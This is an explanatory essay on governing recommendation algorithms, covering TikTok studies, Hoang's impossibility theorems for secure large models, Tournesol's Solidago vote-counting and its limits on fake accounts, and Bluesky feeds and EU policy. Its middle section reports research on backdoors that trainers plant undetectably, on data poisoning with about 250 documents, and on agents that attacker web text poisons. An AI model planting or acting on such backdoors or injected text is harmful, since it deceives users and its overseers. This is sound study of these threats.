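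Testers also have to guess what to look for. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which YouTube searches for "climate change" returned scientific videos, while searches for "climate manipulation" returned mostly unscientific ones. An auditor who tried only the first phrase would have found no problem. According to Google, 15% of its daily search queries were new, so no list of test phrases can cover every query.

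*TikTok a-t-il alimenté les violences de l'automne 2026 ?*, a French study published by TikTok pour la science in November 2026, used people's actual posts rather than bots. School blockades had begun on 1 October, and large demonstrations with serious clashes followed on 17 October, after which the authorities considered suspending TikTok. Benjamin Guinaudeau, Isabelle Guinaudeau and Hugo Subtil analysed 964,000 public videos about the protests, with a total of 16 billion views.

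They found little sign that TikTok had been used to organise violence. Before 17 October, explicit calls for violence had drawn about 100,000 views, compared with 7.5 million for posts giving a time or place to gather. Videos showing violence accounted for 14% of views, and more than half of those views went to news media, which posted 1.6% of all the videos. Small creators' videos showing violence got 34% fewer views than their other videos about the protests, while those from media accounts got 40% more. This is hard to reconcile with an algorithm that promoted violence regardless of who posted it. But ranking, moderation and viewers' tastes could each have produced the difference, and public view counts are not enough to separate their effects.

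View counts also don't show who saw what. If everyone watched the same number of videos, a 14% share could mean that everyone saw 14% violence, or that one person in ten saw only violence while the rest saw about 4%. The three researchers warn that their results do not rule out an effect of personalised recommendations or private messages, the sort of caveat Hoang asks scientists to give. In its headline, the magazine Télérama left out this caveat and declared that TikTok had not encouraged the damage.

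To find out what people saw, the team is asking them to donate their viewing histories. A volunteer requests a copy of her data from TikTok and loads it on a University of Zurich website, where she chooses what to share. The researchers receive the link and date of each video TikTok has shown her since 1 January 2026. These donations will fill much of the gap, but volunteers may differ from other users. Only adults can take part, although secondary school students led the first wave of protest. The histories also don't show which videos the algorithm could have recommended but didn't, or why. To learn that, researchers would have to obtain TikTok's internal data under Article 40.

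### Why some guarantees may be impossible

Hoang and his co-authors see a problem with large AI models that better access would not solve. They assume that the models learn from large amounts of unverified user data, some of it from fake accounts, that they memorise much of it in an enormous number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and that honest users disagree widely. Training repeatedly averages the adjustments computed from different people's data, so an attacker who can shift the average can shift the model.

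No algorithm can fully prevent this, as a small example shows. Suppose 100 accounts rate a video, 90 giving it −1 and 10 giving it +1, and the software is told that ten accounts are fake but not which ones. If the fakes are the ten that gave +1, the average of the honest ratings is −1. If the fakes are all among the 90 that gave −1, that average is about −0.78. The software receives the same ratings in both cases, so its estimate will be off by at least 0.11 in one of them.

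The unavoidable error grows with the share of fake accounts, the disagreement among honest users and the number of parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, according to the paper, nobody can guarantee a squared distance from the honest average below about a million. Spread evenly, that is an error of about a thousandth per parameter, where honest values are around one. An attacker might concentrate the error where it does the most damage, but the theorem is about averages and does not show how the finished model would behave.

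A second theorem, about privacy, leads to a similar conclusion. To guarantee that no one person's data noticeably affects an accurate model, developers would need data from far more people than the model has parameters, and a model with a trillion parameters already has more parameters than there are people in the world. As an exception, a model can learn securely if honest users form a majority, agree with one another and each supply enough data. That might work for labelling photographs of cats, but it will not work for completing the sentence "vaccines are", because honest users disagree about the answer.

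Nobody can guarantee that a model trained on this kind of data is both highly accurate and safe from manipulation and leaks. The paper goes further and concludes that large models are "bound to be dangerous". The theorems alone do not establish that, because the lack of a guarantee does not show how often these models will fail.

The result implies that if a certificate required a guarantee, no large model of this kind could earn one, and the proposed presumption of non-compliance would amount to a ban. Hoang and his co-authors accept this and call for a moratorium on large-scale deployment. Aviation, one of the industries they cite as an example, is less strict. Regulators ask manufacturers to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, roughly one in a billion flight hours, but not that it is impossible. A certificate for AI could likewise set a tolerable failure rate for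 each use, but random tests cannot measure that rate when an attacker picks the inputs.

Testing the finished model may also miss deliberate sabotage. The paper cites a 2022 proof that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness triggered by a secret signal, and that testers could not find it in any practical number of queries. A certifier would therefore have to check where the data came from and how the model was trained. The paper recommends certified data providers and training that outsiders can verify.

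Later experiments mostly support their pessimism. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models learned from far more clean text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. In September 2025 Google reported that it had trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, with a formal privacy guarantee. But the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, and the guarantee protects short passages of text, so someone whose details appear in many passages gets less protection.

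Hoang's current research extends the question to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf as well as answering questions. According to Télécom Paris, he studies how far malicious actors can poison them, and he teaches "real-time AI governance solutions". A one-off certificate is even less adequate for agents, because an agent that reads web pages while it works can encounter an attacker's text long after it was certified.

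## Should the public decide what algorithms recommend?

Even if platforms had to answer for their recommendations and outsiders could check them, someone would still have to decide what a good recommendation is. Hoang and colleagues object that private groups or governments now decide this alone, using data contaminated by fake accounts. They want a community that anyone can join to decide instead, by comparing videos on Tournesol.

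The public's control is limited. Users vote on videos, but the Tournesol team chose the rules for counting the votes, and those rules matter a lot.

### From comparisons to a score

Solidago, the counting procedure, has six steps. Each has a rough counterpart in ordinary politics.

| Step | What the software does | Political principle |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Estimates whether an account belongs to a real, distinct person | One person, one vote |
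| Voting rights | Sets the weight of each user's judgment on each video | Newcomers get a say, but cannot take over |
| Individual preferences | Works out a user's scores from her own comparisons | People speak for themselves |
| Common scale | Corrects for users who exaggerate or who rate only very good videos | Strong language earns no extra votes |
| Aggregation | Combines the users' scores, favouring videos that few people reject | Broad agreement matters more than a majority's enthusiasm |
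| Display | Converts the result to a number between −100 and 100 | Citizens can read the outcome |

An account gains trust if its owner confirms an email address at a domain that Tournesol considers reliable, such as a university's. Trusted users can then vouch for people they know, and the software limits how much trust any one person can pass on.

In the third step, Solidago uses a statistical model that links the gap between two videos' scores to the position of the slider. If one video leads by d points on a user's personal scale, the model predicts that she will move the slider a fraction coth(d) − 1/d of the way towards it, where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. Moving the slider halfway corresponds to a lead of about 1.8 points, and moving it three-quarters of the way to about 4. Solidago chooses the scores that best fit all her comparisons, but pulls them towards zero so that one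 or two comparisons cannot produce an extreme value.

These personal scores are not yet comparable between users. A user who compares only outstanding lectures will give the weakest of them a low score, although most people would rate it far above an average video. Solidago uses the videos that other users have also scored to shift her scale upwards. If the gaps between her scores for those videos are typically twice as wide as other people's, it also shrinks them.

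### How much power fake accounts can get

The second step is Solidago's main defence against fake accounts. It gives untrusted accounts a limited vote, because ignoring them would silence every honest newcomer without a recognised email address. On each video, untrusted accounts can together add 2 votes, plus a tenth of the votes that trusted users cast.

Suppose ten fully trusted users, with one vote each, rate a video publicly. The allowance is then 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 votes. If three untrusted accounts also rate the video, each gets a full vote. Thirty would get 0.1 each, and three hundred 0.01 each. An attacker who has used up the allowance gains nothing by creating more accounts.

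The protection depends heavily on how many trusted people have rated the same video.

| Fully trusted raters | Most votes untrusted accounts can add | Their largest share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 3 | 2.3 | 43% |
| 10 | 3 | 23% |
| 100 | 12 | 11% |

If a video has fewer than three trusted raters, fake accounts can outvote them. Solidago reduces the damage by keeping scores based on few votes close to zero, but an attacker would still do best to target obscure videos.

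The allowance also hurts honest newcomers, because they share it with fake accounts. A retired nurse with an ordinary webmail address might have a full vote on a vaccine video in the morning. If an attacker uses three hundred fake accounts to rate the same video that afternoon, her vote shrinks to about a hundredth of a vote, even though the attacker gains no power beyond the allowance.

Tournesol users can keep a rating private, but it then counts half as much as a public one. Hoang and colleagues justify this by saying that outsiders cannot audit private ratings. Tournesol publishes its code, and anyone who also has the public ratings can check them for suspicious patterns. Political elections, by contrast, keep ballots secret so that vote buyers and bosses can't see how people voted and reward or punish them for it. A hospital doctor who wants to criticise her employer's video on Tournesol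 has to either rate it publicly or lose half the weight of her rating. Half weight seems a reasonable compromise while little depends on the scores, but it would be harder to defend if Tournesol ranked videos for a whole country.

### What the tests and the numbers show

The Solidago paper tests the procedure on simulated communities. The researchers generated the right scores themselves, so they can check how closely Solidago recovers them as the number of users, comparisons and untrustworthy accounts varies. The scores stayed informative even when most accounts were untrustworthy. This is decent evidence that the counting works as intended against the attacks the researchers simulated. The simulations can't show how the procedure would cope with a patient opponent who studies the published code, or whether real users would vote for better videos than YouTube recommends. To test the latter,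 someone would have to give people different feeds and compare what they learned or believed, as Piccardi and colleagues did with hostile posts on X.

By September 2024 Tournesol had more than 10,000 active users, who had made 190,000 comparisons covering 35,000 videos. That is about 19 comparisons per user and, since each comparison involves two videos, about 11 per video. But the comparisons were spread very unevenly. One popular video on the user forum *Tournesol (English)* had 136 comparisons from 47 people. A regular who posted on the same forum had made about 500 comparisons of some 200 videos, and he was the only person who had compared about half of them. On those videos, two fake accounts could outvote him even if he were fully trusted.

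Tournesol's audience on Bluesky, where anyone can publish a feed, is harder to count because the network's public data do not include who has pinned or viewed a feed.

Tournesol is small next to YouTube, which has billions of videos. Télécom Paris calls it a "proof of concept", which seems the right standard for it. The project has shown that volunteers can build and run such a system, but not that the system would withstand the attacks it would attract if it became influential.

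### Whose votes, and whose consensus

A small electorate is vulnerable to fake accounts, and its real users may also be unrepresentative. People who spend an evening comparing videos for a research project are probably more educated and more interested in science than the average YouTube viewer. Solidago can limit the votes of accounts that look fake, but it doesn't make the real ones representative. Tournesol acknowledges on its browser extension's page that it needs "a very large panel of citizens". A larger panel of volunteers would make the scores steadier without necessarily making them more representative, since the new volunteers might resemble the old ones. Choosing users by lot and paying them for their time would address this more directly, but it would cost more than relying on volunteers.

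The email rule probably makes the bias worse, because students and academics have recognised addresses and many other people don't. Vouching and the allowance for untrusted accounts reduce this effect. Checking identity papers would treat people more equally, but it would also require them to give sensitive documents to a small association.

Early votes may influence later ones too. VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations* describes the science on crowdsourced recommendation as mixed and uses Reddit as a cautionary example, citing research on how much a single extra upvote can matter. Tournesol asks people to compare videos rather than upvote them, which takes more thought, but its scores are public and could sway people in the same way.

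A deeper objection is that people disagree about what is good, so a single score has to favour somebody. Solidago addresses this by favouring videos that few people reject. In an invented example, 70 of 100 users give one video +4 and 30 give it −3, while all 100 give another video +1. The divisive video has the higher average, 1.9 to 1. But the other video ranks higher, by +1 to −3, if videos are scored at the 20th percentile, the highest score that at least four-fifths of users equal or exceed.

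This is a sensible choice for a project that wants less divisive feeds, but it gives determined minorities something like a veto. If 30% of voters distrusted vaccines, they could keep an accurate video about vaccines from scoring well. It also makes sabotaging a video easier than promoting one. Under a plain 20th-percentile rule, untrusted accounts with 23% of the votes, as in the example of the ten trusted users, could give a low score to a video that all ten liked. Solidago limits how far any vote can move a score, so the real effect would be smaller.

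X's Community Notes is the largest test of this kind of rule. Volunteers write corrections to posts, and X displays a correction only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Hoang and colleagues criticise the system. Agreement takes time, so a note often appears after most people have seen the post. Wired also reported in 2023 that groups of contributors were coordinating their votes. Still, Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that posts spread much less once a note was attached, but because notes arrive late, they reduced a post's total spread far less.

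Slowness would hurt Tournesol less when it recommends a lecture that will still be worth watching in a year, but it is a weakness with breaking news. A false video about a riot can reach millions of people before anyone on Tournesol has compared it with anything, and YouTube's own recommendations continue whatever Tournesol does. Solidago's trust scores help against infiltration by making it difficult for one person to run fifty accounts, but they help much less against fifty real people who agree in a private chat how to vote.

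### Letting each user choose

A shared score would be unnecessary if everyone could pick a ranking to suit them. Bluesky has let users do this since 2023, with mixed results. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected data on 88,302 custom feeds and interviewed 24 people who make them and two who build the tools. The median feed had three likes, which they used as a proxy for subscribers, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000.

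Most of the feeds collect posts that contain a chosen word or hashtag. Their creators are unpaid, often pay for servers themselves, and lack the detailed data on users' behaviour that Bluesky keeps. One creator compared the role to that of a librarian who keeps the room tidy and welcoming. These feeds are far from an open market in rival algorithms, but they suit some communities well. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed of the same name that shows academics posts about research papers. It reports that the feed has had sustained use, and that such feeds let researchers study recommendation algorithms with real users without partnering with a company.

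The best-known success is the "For You" feed. *Serving the For You feed* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 72,000 people use it and that one volunteer runs it from a gaming PC in a living room. So computing costs need not keep small groups out, at least for short text posts. But the feed recommends what people with similar tastes have liked, which is closer to what the big platforms do than to Tournesol's use of considered judgments. Many people apparently want a feed that learns from their clicks when they are free to choose.

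Bluesky has more than 45 million accounts, so even this feed reaches a small fraction of them. Easier tools may help. *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds* describes a tool that lets people create a feed by typing what they want in ordinary language. Most users will probably still keep the default feed.

Individual choice also gives no say to someone who catches a disease from a neighbour whose chosen feed is full of videos alleging a vaccine cover-up. A shared score gives that person a vote, but people disagree about whether they should have one, because they would be voting on what another adult watches. Tournesol mostly avoids this disagreement for now, since only people who choose its recommendations see them. Hoang would have to address it if a large platform made such scores its default.

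### Obliging platforms to open up

Algorithmic pluralism would bring the kind of choice Bluesky offers to platforms whose owners do not want it. *For Algorithmic Pluralism!* (2024), an appeal published in Le Monde by researchers, media executives and associations, calls for users to be able to configure their own recommendation and moderation systems, and for other organisations to be able to offer such features on existing networks. The signatories compare this with the rules that made telecoms operators connect to their competitors. Like Hoang and his co-authors, they reject a choice between control by companies and control by the state, and warn against replacing economic power with administrative power.

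The Tournesol Association signed the appeal. Hoang did not sign it under his own name (the Hoang on the list is Aymeril Hoang, a consultant), so it is safer to treat the appeal as the association's position. The association would gain from the appeal because its browser extension cannot reach people who watch YouTube in the phone app.

The idea has since gained support in the French parliament. An inquiry into TikTok's psychological effects on minors published its report in September 2025. *Report of the parliamentary committee of enquiry into the psychological effects* (Blocman, 2025) lists among the inquiry's 43 proposals an obligation of algorithmic pluralism in EU law, modelled on media pluralism. Laure Miller, who wrote the inquiry's report, called it "indispensable" at the committee's closing meeting, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 32* (2025). In addition to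 pluralism, the committee asked for stricter application of the DSA and stiffer penalties.

How much pluralism achieves depends on how platforms implement it and what data outside feeds receive. The inquiry's full report, the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (2025), describes TikTok's version of the profiling-free feed required by the DSA as a typical example of a company applying a duty deceptively. A platform that opposes outside feeds could likewise hide them deep in its menus. Providers of these feeds will struggle to match the platform's own ranking without data on what users watch, but that data is a record of people's private interests, and opening a platform to a hundred providers means trusting a hundred companies or associations with it.

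Regulators can instead order the platform to change its feed, as the European Commission is trying to do with TikTok. An order covers everyone who uses the app, including teenagers who never open the settings, and in this respect it is clearly better than individual choice or pluralism. But it is better suited to removing a known danger than to deciding what should replace it, and a ministry should not rank the news. Enforcement also needs staff. The inquiry's chairman, Arthur Delaporte, told the closing meeting that only 23 people at Arcom, the French regulator, worked on digital matters.

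Some proposals would let users vote inside the platform. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) suggests a "daily algorithm ballot" in which users vote on temporary priorities for the feed, such as more local news. This would give the public some control over a default that everyone sees, which Tournesol can't do from outside. It would also attract organised voting, and the paper proposes software to detect manipulation. Both are design ideas rather than results, and a platform funded by advertising has little reason to try them.

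### Paying for alternatives

Hoang's February 2026 column ends with a call to "invest heavily" in "sovereign alternatives" that meet democratic standards. His reasons are political as well as technical. He considers the digital giants disturbingly close either to Chinese authoritarianism or to an American power that President Macron has called neo-colonial. Hoang names five projects:

- EU OS, a proposed operating system for public administrations
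- Framasoft, a French association that provides free software
- Mastodon, a decentralised social network
- EuroSky, a European project built around Bluesky's technology
- Tournesol, the only one of the five that he describes as specialising in recommendation

Hoang does not say how much money the projects he recommends need, who should pay or who should choose the recipients. The choice of recipients matters because he leads one of the projects. Who pays matters for independence, because a government that funds a recommender system can threaten to stop. Cheng and colleagues list other ways to fund a network, including donations, subscriptions and ownership by its members.

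The column is inconsistent about whether this money should replace sanctions. According to a highlighted quotation, investment could be wiser "rather than sanctions against TikTok, YouTube, and Meta". In the final paragraph, Hoang asks for the investment and adds that it "also" seems wise to take a harsher tone, as the Commission has done with TikTok. The final paragraph is probably the better guide to his view, because the "rather than" sentence appears only in the highlighted quotation, and editors often write those. The final paragraph also fits the rest of the column, where Hoang devotes far more space to accusing the platforms than to describing their replacements.

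The two policies work better together. People stay on a network because their friends and favourite creators are there, so a well-funded European alternative could attract few users as long as the incumbents can keep others out. A fine alone would leave TikTok's users on TikTok, with a feed that TikTok designs. If the law required platforms to admit outside feeds, a publicly funded recommender system would have users on the day it launched. Enforcing that law would require regulators willing to punish a platform that refused.
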